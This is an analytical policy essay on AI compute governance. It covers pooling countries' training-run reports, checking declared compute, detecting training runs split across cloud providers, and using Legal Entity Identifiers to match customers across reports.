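The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Pooling reports doesn't remove the need for that verification, because an international agency is no better off for having more false reports than a national authority has.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, consider how a regulator might catch a developer that understates its training compute or fails to declare a model at all. For understatement, they suggest calculating the same total in two ways. One is the calculation from chips and hours in the first section. The other uses the size of the model and of its training data, which for most language models gives a simple approximation:

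FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token (a word or part of a word), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 10^26 operations (FLOP), which should take about 69 million chip-hours.

If the developer declares only 7 million chip-hours for this model, something is wrong. But if it declares 35 million, the regulator can't be sure, because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. The comparison can therefore expose a crude lie but will rarely show whether a run was just above or below a threshold. It also fails if the developer falsifies all the inputs consistently.

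A third estimate, from the electricity used during training, would make it harder to lie consistently. So would the cloud provider's records, although Erben and colleagues note that these give only an upper limit on the size of a run. They also note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need either to enforce EU law abroad or to get help from other governments. This is an argument for pooling, because the Commission already receives developers' notifications and could compare them with foreign providers' reports.

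Undeclared runs are harder to detect. Regulators could map large clusters from company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use, and then ask the owners what they were running. They could also work backwards from a released model. Larger training runs tend to produce better models fairly predictably, so a model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest deserves a closer look, although good engineering might also explain the difference. Whistleblowers could help with both problems, provided the law protected them.

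Some reports would be accurate but misleading. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that unclear rules on what to count create loopholes. If country A counts the computation used to generate artificial training data and country B doesn't, a developer could accurately report very different totals for the same training run. Countries would need common counting rules before anyone could compare the pooled reports.

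Chip registers and inspections would each provide information that the reports can't. A register would show which sites had much more capacity than their reported runs could account for, so the agency would know where to send inspectors.

An inspector could count the chips and question the staff, but would learn little about a computation by looking at the racks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining taps on the data centre's network with an auditing system that reveals only what both sides have agreed to disclose. Repeated computation and physical monitoring would guard against tampering. The UN board also suggests simpler devices, such as power meters that detect interference, though these can't show what the chips are computing. It reports that expert opinions on building verification into the chips range from feasible in two years for tens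 of millions of dollars to impossible. None of these methods is ready, and David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would have to rely on means such as inspectors and satellites.

Until such tools exist, the best reply to this objection is that a developer would need its cloud provider to lie too in order to hide a large run from its government. The UN board describes a system in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the cloud provider checks the notice before supplying the chips. Amazon or Microsoft would be risking its entire cloud business to protect one customer, which seems a fairly strong deterrent. The deterrent is weaker where the two companies have close ties, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all made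 significant investments in Anthropic. If the developer controls the data centre itself, there is no cloud provider to check the notice.

### Showing rivals who is building what

Better reports are also more valuable to competitors and spies. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply its compute and compete with it, may learn about its business and compute needs and use this information in their own strategies. A company with that concern would be unlikely to welcome the same information going to thirty governments.

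Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic has not told its future shareholders how much it pays each of its three cloud providers. If pooled reports included the amount of compute it rented from each, readers could make a reasonable estimate of those payments. Not everyone thinks this information should stay secret, though. Strauss and O'Reilly think the secrecy makes the market more fragile, and they want the US financial regulator to demand more detail.

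*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes criteria for what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should share with their counterparts abroad. For each kind of information, Thurnherr considers whether it includes companies' trade secrets and whether a leak could help others build more capable models or harm national security. If neither is true, the institute should share it. If either is clearly true, the institute should not share it with the whole network for now, though it might still share it with a trusted ally. Uncertain cases depend on the country's priorities.

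Thurnherr doesn't discuss training-run reports, but they would probably fail the first test, since they contain customers' names, spending and plans. Thurnherr would normally keep pre-release test results out of the network until the model is released, because they might leak to competitors or foreign rivals. After that, sharing them is a matter of judgement. A similar compromise for training-run reports might be to send them to one or two close allies during the run and to a wider group once the model was public. The delay would protect most of the commercial value, but the other countries would lose the chance to act before the model came out.

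If reporting is voluntary, companies that think an institute shares too much may stop giving it information, and Thurnherr notes that an institute may not know what to ask for. A legal duty to report would largely solve this problem for the reports, but companies might still become less willing to help in other ways, such as giving testers early access to models.

The main reply is that much of this information is already public. Epoch AI based its estimates on company statements, financial filings and analysts' figures, and could identify Anthropic's Indiana campus and say roughly how many chips it had. Foreign intelligence agencies presumably know more. A leak from a pool would reveal much less about a developer's total compute than about when each of its runs began, how large it was and when it would end. Those details become much less valuable after a year or two. But a pool would contain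 them for every developer at once, and international bodies get hacked too.

### Auditing companies' use of compute

Even people who want much closer oversight of AI companies may prefer an alternative to pooling. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies account for all the compute they use and let outside auditors check the figures. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI.

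Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how this would work. The company records every job on its chips in a database, including the type of chip, the hours used, the time and who ran it. It adds details that depend on the kind of work, such as the code and data behind a research experiment. It converts the different chips into a common unit and splits the total by purpose. The categories include research that could make its models more capable, research with little effect on capabilities, serving customers and checking for misuse. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.

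The company might then publish the results every two weeks. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 21% goes to customers and 7% is idle. The company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside the capabilities category, so that readers could judge whether it had classified them fairly. An auditor would verify the figures and list any discrepancies it could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to become part of companies' financial reports or a legal requirement, so that false disclosures would carry a real penalty.

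Working from a developer's own logs would show how much compute it uses for experiments, which a training-run report can't. A report that a developer used 10^26 FLOP in one run doesn't show whether that was most of its research compute or a small part. Lifland argues that slowing training runs alone would let software improvements accumulate, ready for sudden use once a large run was approved. Slowing those improvements too requires knowing how much compute goes into experiments. The method also works in data centres that the developer controls, because it doesn't depend on a provider's invoice.

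Cloud providers could also compare records without any government. Egan and Heim wanted them to do this, subject to antitrust law, to catch training runs split between providers. The largest providers operate in many countries, so Amazon already has the records to add up a customer's use of its data centres in A, B and C. It would need other providers' records only if the customer also used Microsoft or Google. The drawback is that these companies are among a developer's main competitors, as Anthropic's prospectus shows in its own case.

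| | Pooled training-run reports | Verified allocation disclosures | Sharing among providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes out | Customer, owners, size and dates of each large run | How a company divides all its compute between kinds of work | Names and usage of large customers |
| Who sees it | Other countries' authorities or an agency | The public sees the shares, the auditor sees the logs | Other cloud providers, some of them competitors |
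| Whose compute it covers | Anyone who rents enough from a reporting provider | Companies that take part | Customers of the providers that take part |
| What it is most likely to miss | Runs on the developer's own chips, unless owners must report too | Compute that the company hides from its auditor | Runs on the developer's own chips or with other providers |

Disclosures are probably better than pooled reports for supervising a well-known company that cooperates. They give the public useful figures without publishing the dates of individual runs, and the detailed logs go only to an auditor. But they would not reveal an unknown developer that never agreed to take part.

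They also depend on the auditor seeing everything. Lifland says auditors must check both that the company used its visible compute as claimed and that it had no hidden compute elsewhere. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat during one. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been about 100,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks at the speed assumed earlier.

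Pooled reports could help with this problem. Dean and Larsen list the use of outside compute among the attacks that worry them most. A US auditor cannot easily find out whether one of the company's subsidiaries has rented chips in Malaysia, but the Malaysian authority would have a report on the rental if the contract was large enough. Audits and pooled reports would therefore work better together. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from domestic to international measures as early as feasible, and comparing audits with foreign cloud reports might be a modest way to start.

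### Is training compute still a useful measure?

Governments chose thresholds in FLOP because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. A developer can now improve a model by giving it more compute to reason with when it answers a question, by training it further for specific tasks, or by using other models to produce its training data. Erben and colleagues also cite a 2024 critique by the researcher Sara Hooker, who argued that small models often outperform larger ones and that the legal thresholds had no clear scientific basis.

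Spending figures also show that final training runs use only part of developers' compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. A pool that recorded only final training runs might therefore miss most of the computation behind a new model.

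But the same figures are evidence that developing a leading model still takes enormous compute. OpenAI's total grew about 17-fold in two years. If the company could have got the same results with clever methods on a small cluster, it would have had little reason to rent so much hardware for research. Erben and colleagues warned in 2025 that thresholds would become useless if developers stopped enlarging their base models and instead improved them afterwards with little compute, though they saw no sign of this. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, still considers training compute important enough to ask companies to publish it for every model.

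The alternatives to compute also have problems. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer can make a model perform badly in a test on purpose. The cost of training is harder to define than the number of operations, and it falls as chips improve. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute remains the best measure available before a model's release. They would use it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, not to decide which ones are dangerous. Pooled reports seem suited to the same use. A report of a large run is a good reason to ask questions, but not finding one is only weak evidence that a model is harmless.

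To keep the measure useful, Erben and colleagues would count all the computation that directly adjusts a model's parameters, including later training. This would make pooling more valuable when a developer does the main training in country A and the later training in country B, because neither country's authority could work out the total from its own reports.

The threshold would also have to rise as training runs grow. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to catch only the leading models would need to double about every six months. A single regulator could manage that, but thirty would have to act at the same time. If A raised its threshold to 2×10^26 FLOP while B stayed at 10^26, the same contract could produce a report in B and none in A. Each increase would also allow the parts of a split run to be larger without triggering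 a report.

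## Whether pooled reports would reveal a run split across countries

Suppose three countries each require cloud providers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP because their governments want to know about runs that large. A developer splits a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP equally among three providers, one in each country. Each provider supplies only 4×10^25 FLOP and has nothing to report, so the agency receives no reports of the run to pool.

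Pooling can therefore work only if the reporting threshold is well below the level of concern. The developer would need to split the same run into at least 12 parts to hide it under a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and at least 120 under a threshold of 10^24. The lower threshold comes from *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), which contains the most detailed method for finding split runs.

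Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a high reporting threshold might by itself make it hard to hide a training run by splitting it among providers. They reasoned that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold were just above the largest runs of the day, a developer hiding a next-generation run would need more than ten providers and would struggle to find that many with enough chips. This argument is reasonable for a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP, but it doesn't cover a run only slightly above the threshold, which a developer can divide between two providers. Heim and colleagues also thought that information about compute use below the threshold could help regulators find customers who were splitting up their work.

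In Europe, at least, splitting a run across countries doesn't change the developer's legal duties. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote the AI Act's test, the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Three parts of 4×10^25 FLOP each therefore count as one run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Splitting the run only makes a failure to notify the European Commission less likely to be detected.

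A lower reporting threshold would produce many more reports. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, a cluster of 30,000 chips takes 96 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 23 hours to reach 10^24. In a year, it could generate at most three reports under the higher threshold and 378 under the lower one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar dilemma over small data centres. Exempting sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips would make monitoring much less burdensome, but better algorithms let such sites do more, and a developer can combine several of them.

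Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold out of date. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a level that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take about 4×10^24 three years later. A government tracking a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering its thresholds, whereas one tracking only the leading models would have to raise them. Pool members who disagreed about which to track would have trouble agreeing on a reporting threshold.

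### How the detection method works

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model, and that those providers can record the hardware, duration and network traffic of every job without looking at the customer's code or data. They also assume that the providers know who each customer is and tell one another, or a central body, about large jobs, perhaps using a code number instead of the customer's name. Finally, they assume that a typical run lasts about 100 days and that no developer would want to spend more than about 18 months on one. They would count the method as a success if it forced a developer to stretch a run over three years or more, because other models would have overtaken the developer's model by the time it was ready.

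Each provider begins by sorting its customers' jobs. If a customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise it compares the job with three limits:

| What the provider measures | Limit | One part of the run in the example, on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the level of concern | 4×10^25 FLOP, above the limit |
| Speed | Low enough that a leading model would take three to four years; for 10^26 FLOP in three years, about 10^18 operations a second | 4×10^18 operations a second, above the limit |
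| Bandwidth between machines | Similar to that of the best links between AI chips | Probably above the limit, since training normally needs very fast links |

A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, one that reaches one or two counts as potential training, and the provider drops the rest. Seferis and Fist chose this strict rule because they would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one. They also argue that disguising a job can't get it under the limits, because adding fake activity to make training look like something else doesn't remove the operations that training needs.

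A reporting duty based only on total compute would provide less of this protection, because a short job on a very large number of chips can stay below 10^24 FLOP and still exceed the speed limit.

Whoever holds the reports then takes one customer at a time and examines every period between the start of its earliest job and the end of its latest. For jobs that follow one another, they add up the compute and divide it by the time the jobs took together. They flag the customer for inspection if the total compute reaches the level of concern or the average speed reaches the speed limit.

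For jobs that run at the same time, the method does the same sum but includes only those that exchange a lot of data. Sites that train one model together must keep sending each other their changes to its parameters. Seferis and Fist would estimate this traffic by multiplying the size of a leading model by the expected number of updates, and set the limit for including jobs at a hundredth of that or less, to be safe. A last test combines consecutive and simultaneous jobs.

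Suppose the developer in the example trains a model on 30,000 chips in A for 39 days, copies the partly trained model to B, trains it there for another 39 days, and finishes it in C. The running total is 4×10^25 FLOP after the job in A and 8×10^25 after the job in B. The method also counts jobs that the customer has ordered but not started, so the pool could flag the run as soon as the developer signed its contract in C.

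The developer could instead use 10,000 chips in each country at once. The run would again take about 116 days. The agency would add up the three parts only if it had evidence of heavy network traffic between them.

The speed limit reduces the need for pooling. Each of the three simultaneous parts runs at about four times the limit, so A's authority could flag the part in A without knowing about the others. Heim and colleagues recommended recording speed as well as total compute for a similar reason. Pooled records of speed would help mainly with slower runs. Three parts that each ran just below the limit would together complete 1.2×10^26 FLOP in about 14 months, within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow.

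However, about 2,600 chips are enough to perform 10^18 operations a second. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so it would exceed the limit several hundred times over on an ordinary day. A high speed shows that a customer could be training a leading model, but an authority needs the total number of operations to judge whether the customer has done enough computation to have finished one.

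Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting split runs is probably both feasible and practical. They support this with an argument and algorithms, but they did not test the algorithms on a cloud provider's records, so nobody knows what share of split runs the method would find or how many innocent customers it would flag. They also give no figures for the limits on bandwidth and traffic, which would greatly affect both numbers.

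### Which providers take part, and what they can see

The assumed number of providers is slightly optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names ten: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and CoreWeave in the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu in China. Some of these may be unable to host a leading model's training. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, which seems right as long as every provider reports to the same place.

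Whether pooled reports would reveal a split run depends largely on which providers are missing. Roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, according to estimates cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, and a substantial share of the rest is in China. If either country stayed out, the pooled reports would cover all of a split run only if the developer had used no data centres there.

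The assumption about traffic is harder to satisfy. The provider in A can see how much data leaves its cluster and which internet addresses receive it, but it may not know that one of those addresses belongs to a job at another provider in B. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) think that data volumes and addresses might reveal a run split across several sites, but that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. They also think developers could probably mask the pattern.

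The proposed reports wouldn't contain enough information for this test either. They cover login addresses and, at most, large data flows that involve a country of concern. Finding parts of a run that operate simultaneously would require each report to also list how much data the job exchanged with each outside address.

More reliable traffic records won't be available soon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a time and a mathematical fingerprint for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator could later show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The device is so far only a schematic design, and the proposal doesn't address undeclared clusters.

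### Two hundred reports without names

The method examines one customer's jobs at a time, so it can't start until someone knows that the customers in A, B and C are the same company. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify who their customers were or share that information with the US government. The November rule on advanced chips partly changed this by requiring data centres to look for owners in particular countries, but these checks won't show whether two companies from other countries have the same owner.

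Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one company poses as several customers, but a provider can do that only for its own accounts. Heim and colleagues say that reliably linking accounts to real people and companies is one of the problems that still need work, and AI may be making this harder. They mention websites that claimed in 2024 to use AI to produce convincing pictures of identity documents.

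If the agency can recognise customers across reports, for instance because every report carries an entity identifier, a computer can easily sort 200 reports by customer and add up each customer's compute. Without names or identifiers, the computer has to work out which reports might belong together, and 200 reports form 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three.

The amount of compute doesn't help to choose among the possible groups of three reports. If every report is for 4×10^25 FLOP, every group adds up to more than 10^26 FLOP, and the method would flag all 1.3 million groups.

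Dates would narrow the search considerably. If the 200 jobs started at random times over a year, about 490 groups of three would have started in the same week by coincidence. If the jobs also came in ten equally common lengths, only about five of those groups would have finished together too, few enough for an inspector to look into. But this works only if the developer started and finished all three parts together. The inspector would also have to search separately for runs with more parts, and 200 reports form nearly 65 million groups of four.

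A lower reporting threshold catches smaller parts of a split run, but it also brings in more reports, and the number of possible groups of reports grows much faster than the number of reports. Ten times as many reports would form about a thousand times as many groups of three. An agency that pools reports above a threshold of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs to identify the customers behind them much more than one that collects reports of only a few very large runs.

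### False alarms and who investigates them

Even with reliable names, the method would flag many customers who had done nothing wrong. The test for consecutive jobs is particularly crude because it uses no evidence that the jobs belong together. A company that trained three unrelated models one after another, each with 4×10^25 FLOP, would look exactly like the developer in the example. An authority could tell them apart by finding out whether the customer had moved a half-trained model from A to B, but the method doesn't include this check.

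In some cases the law may be unclear about whether two jobs count as one run. A developer might train a small model one year and use it the next as the starting point for another model. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that the AI Act doesn't settle whether the earlier compute counts if the starting model was below the threshold. They estimate that such reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of about ten. Authorities in different countries might add up the same reports and disagree about whether a run was above the level of concern.

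Simultaneous jobs with heavy traffic between them are better evidence of a single run, but a single run on several sites can be lawful. Kryś and colleagues report that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, and expect the practice to spread because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, so developers could already divide large runs between data centres then, contrary to what Heim and colleagues wrote that year. Even if the pooled reports correctly showed that such a run was split, the agency would still have to find out whether the developer had declared it.

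Other alarms would come from jobs that weren't training. A company that serves a popular model from thousands of chips can exceed the limits on compute and speed within a day. Better classification could reduce these false alarms. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings such as a chip's temperature and power draw. It was 98.2% accurate in telling training from other work, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the jobs that were not training.

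If providers hosted 1,000 large jobs in a year and only 50 were training, that error rate would produce about 29 mistaken flags and at most 50 correct ones. Accuracy may be lower in practice, since Rahman and Tajdari tested single machines rather than clusters of thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that classification becomes less accurate when a developer distributes training across providers, which is the case considered here.

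Rahman and Tajdari think that Seferis and Fist's defence would fail if customers could disguise training from their own provider. That seems too strong, because the defence needs only a rough sorting of jobs by size, speed and bandwidth, and a large run can't easily look small. But the rougher the sorting, the larger the number of harmless jobs the agency has to examine.

Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given what could happen to a customer whose provider wrongly reported it to a regulator. Seferis and Fist, by contrast, assume that false alarms won't do too much harm because only a few companies can afford to train leading models. That is convincing for jobs near 10^26 FLOP, but less so for jobs near 10^24, which need only about 1,000 chips for a month and are within the reach of many more customers.

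Somebody would have to investigate each alarm, and Seferis and Fist say little about this beyond suggesting that a regulator could carry out an inspection. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) make a related proposal for enforcing American export rules. Cloud providers would report each large customer's total compute use twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited private auditors. Avellar and Grunewald think providers would probably need a system for sharing information with each other, like the one American banks use against fraud.

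Private auditors could do much of a small authority's routine work. But a report every six months would be too slow to stop a run. If the developer in the example began in early January, it would finish in late April, more than two months before the first report. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated customer could evade it.

Someone also has to take the lead when an alarm concerns three countries. A's authority can demand answers only about the job in A. The developer's home government could question the developer's managers about all three jobs, but it may prefer not to know. Instead, A, B and C could all ask the developer at the same time where each job's starting parameters came from and where its final parameters went. If the developer had trained three separate models, it could show all three, but if it had divided one run, it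 would have to explain what the other two jobs had produced. Even so, three governments would have discussed an innocent developer's contracts before closing the matter.

### Training with little communication between sites

Seferis and Fist name one case in which their method would fail. If the sites could train almost independently, they would exchange too little data for anyone to recognise them as parts of the same run. When Seferis and Fist wrote their paper, researchers had shown this only for models far smaller than the leading ones. Research published in 2026 makes the problem more serious, since advances in distributed training could let developers carry out the largest runs on scattered hardware, as Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

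The problem is smaller if the pool can recognise customers. The authorities could then leave out the traffic test, which is there to reduce false alarms, and add up all of a customer's simultaneous jobs, whether or not the sites were exchanging data. This would flag the split run, but also every large company that trained several models at once.

Losing the traffic data would matter much more if the developer used three front companies, because heavy traffic between apparently unrelated customers is good evidence that they are working together. Without it, the agency would have little besides dates and chip types to link their reports. Seferis and Fist point out that a run split into 100 small parts would be harder to detect than one split into ten larger parts, and small parts are also more likely to fall below the reporting threshold.

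Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and compute of clusters. Some of these would complement pooled reports. For example, an accountant who traced three companies' payments to the same source would show the authorities a connection between the companies that was missing from the reports.

Inspecting chips would avoid the need for a reporting threshold. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) analyses a system in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of their work and an inspector later examines a random sample of chips. If a developer spreads a run over twice as many chips, each chip does half the work and saves about half as many snapshots, but the inspector is twice as likely to pick a chip that took part. The paper proves that a developer can't reduce the chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips. With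 reports, by contrast, splitting a run into smaller parts makes detection less likely. However, the chips would need suitable firmware, and inspectors would need access to them in every country where the developer might train.

### Which splits a pool would catch

The table assumes that providers report every job above 10^24 FLOP, that all three countries take part, and that the level of concern is 10^26 FLOP.

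| How the developer divides a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP | Would the pool reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Consecutive parts, under its own name | Yes, but three unrelated models would look the same |
| Simultaneous parts with heavy traffic, under its own name | Yes |
| Simultaneous parts with little traffic, under its own name | Yes, if the pool adds up all the customer's jobs and accepts more false alarms |
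| Front companies, with heavy traffic between sites | Perhaps, if the reports record the traffic and where it goes |
| Front companies, with little traffic between sites | Probably not without a tip or financial evidence |
| More than 120 parts, each below the reporting threshold | No, unless a provider notices that several accounts belong together |
| One part in a country outside the pool, or in an undeclared data centre | Only the other two parts, which add up to 8×10^25 FLOP |

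The pool works best in the first three rows, where the developer has used its own name. Such a developer may not have meant to hide anything. It may have rented chips wherever it could find enough electricity, then miscalculated its total or interpreted in its own favor what the law required it to count. A pool would be useful to a regulator such as the European Commission in these cases, even if it never exposed a deliberate attempt to hide a run.

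A developer that wanted to deceive its government would be more likely to sign its contracts through companies with no visible link to one another. Pooling would still make this harder, because the developer would have to set up the companies, keep their payments separate and avoid obvious similarities in dates and hardware. The authorities' chance of catching it would depend mainly on how well they could recognise that the companies had the same owner.

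## Recognising the same customer in different countries' reports

A customer's name doesn't reliably show whether two reports concern the same company. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, gives an example in its *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019). Italy's central register of bank loans used to identify foreign borrowers by name and country. One bank might enter a company as "ABC S.A." and another as "ABC Société anonyme", so the register often treated one borrower as two and divided its debts between them. It could also merge two companies with similar names. An agency that sorted training-run reports by customer name would risk dividing one customer's run between two records.

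### Why one customer has several names

Large companies usually sign contracts abroad through local subsidiaries. Each subsidiary is a separate legal entity with its own name, address and tax number, so providers in Ireland and Singapore might truthfully report two different companies that belong to the same group.

Names also change between scripts. ByteDance's Chinese name is 字节跳动, or Zijie Tiaodong in the standard romanisation. A computer comparing the two Latin spellings would detect almost no resemblance.

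A reseller buys compute from a cloud provider and rents it to its own customers. The provider's report would name the reseller, which may not be training anything itself. A developer that bought from three resellers would look like three customers, and a hundred small firms that bought from one reseller would look like a single very large customer.

Shell companies have little or no business of their own. Some have ordinary legal or tax purposes, but an owner can also use one to keep their name off a contract. Employees can similarly keep their company's name off small purchases by opening accounts in their own names. This is less plausible for large runs. At the chip speed assumed in earlier sections and $2 per chip-hour, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and an individual who spent that much would attract attention.

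### The Legal Entity Identifier

Financial regulators have a partial solution in the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that names one legal entity in the same way in every country. The G20 endorsed it in 2012, after the financial crisis had shown how hard it was to establish quickly who was on the other side of a cross-border deal. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit organisation, runs the system under a committee of public authorities, the Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC). The code has 20 characters:

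| Characters | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Prefix of the organisation that first issued the code |
| 5–6 | Two zeros |
| 7–18 | Letters and digits specific to the entity |
| 19–20 | Check digits |

The check digits catch typing errors. A computer replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the resulting number by 97. If the remainder isn't 1, someone has mistyped the code.

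Forty accredited organisations issue the codes, including stock exchanges, business registers and the data company Bloomberg. A company applies for its own code or authorises someone else to do so. The issuer checks the application against a business register or other reliable documents before publishing the record. An entity may have only one code, which it keeps if it moves to another issuer, and no other entity ever receives it. Once a year the company should confirm its details and the issuer should check them again, usually for a fee. In 2019 companies almost everywhere could get a code for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less, according to the FSB.

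Each record has two levels of data. Level 1 covers who the entity is: its official name and addresses, the business register that lists it, and its number there. In June 2026, GLEIF considered 87.9% of these records fully confirmed by public sources. The names are fairly easy to compare across languages. In March, 95.6% of records included a name and address in Latin script, and 79.5% used only basic, unaccented characters, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). Level 2 covers who owns the entity and is much less complete.

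By August 2026, GLEIF had 3,416,672 records. Of these, 1,195,418 (35%) had lapsed because the company had not renewed them, and only 141,155 (about 4%) were linked to a parent with its own code. GLEIF had marked 6,483 codes (about 0.2%) as duplicates.

A lapsed code can still be used to match two reports, because it still belongs to the same company. But its record may not show a later merger, change of name or new owner. The FSB also warns that an issuer might give the company a second code by mistake if the first record shows an old name.

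### Parents in the accounts and people in control

The low share of records with a parent doesn't mean that companies ignore the question. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) shows that 99% had answered it by June. Their answers about the direct parent were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No parent under the system's definition | 89% |
| A parent that has a code | 4% |
| A parent that has no code | 4% |
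| The information is not public | 3% |

The definition of "ultimate parent" explains much of this. GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* describes the ultimate parent as the highest-level company that consolidates the entity's accounts, adding the entity's figures to its own as though they were one business. The ROC chose this definition because it works for every industry, is fairly similar across countries and is regularly reviewed by outside auditors.

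Defining a parent by consolidated accounts is a poor way to find a hidden owner. A person doesn't publish consolidated accounts, so if one person directly owns two companies, both can truthfully say that they have no parent. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists control by individuals among the accepted reasons for not naming a parent. Others are that the controlling company doesn't have to consolidate, that nobody is known to control the entity, or that the information isn't public. Britain and the United States told the FSB in 2019 that data on control would be more useful to them. The United States added that the system missed joint ventures and companies that shared directors.

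Companies also answer "no parent" far too often for that answer to be suspicious. In 2019, the holders of 54% of Indian codes and 39% of Italian ones gave control by individuals as the reason. When companies do name a direct parent that has a code, issuers have fully confirmed only about half of the links, and they have only the company's word for about 43%.

Other records fill some of these gaps:

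| Source | What it identifies | Main difficulty for a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Tax number | A taxpayer in one country | A group has a different number in each country |
| Company-register number | A legal entity in one register | Two registers can use the same number, so a report must also name the register |
| Legal Entity Identifier | A legal entity in any country | Most companies don't have one, and its parent data rarely lead to a person |
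| Beneficial-ownership register | The people who own or control a company | Access and coverage differ, and people have no common international code |

The company-register number is the most practical substitute for an LEI, because a provider can copy it from the customer's proof of incorporation. An LEI record normally contains the same number, so an agency could link a report that has only the number to one that has only the LEI. Italy, Spain and France cautioned in the FSB's review that this works only if the LEI's issuer has recorded the register correctly.

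Beneficial-ownership registers come closest to showing whether two companies have the same owner. They usually list people who hold more than about a quarter of a company or control it in some other way. The European Union had required its members to open these registers to the public, but in November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down that requirement because it interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data. Anti-money-laundering authorities kept their access, so the ruling hurt journalists and foreign researchers more. An AI regulator might need a new law to get the access those authorities have.

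The American setback was more serious for pooling. A 2021 law required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. The duty now applies only to foreign companies registered to do business there, and even they need not report American owners. If a developer set up two companies in Delaware, the federal register would not show that they had the same owner. A pool would therefore depend on providers' own know-your-customer checks.

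### What happened when regulators required the code

Companies seldom get a code until a regulator requires it. By 2019, the FSB's members had issued 101 rules that mentioned the code, and 49 of those rules required at least some companies to have one. In derivatives trading, where many countries made the code compulsory, it identified the reporting company in close to 100% of trades by value in most member jurisdictions. But only 2–7% of all eligible companies in Canada, the European Union and the United States had a code, and the share was lower elsewhere.

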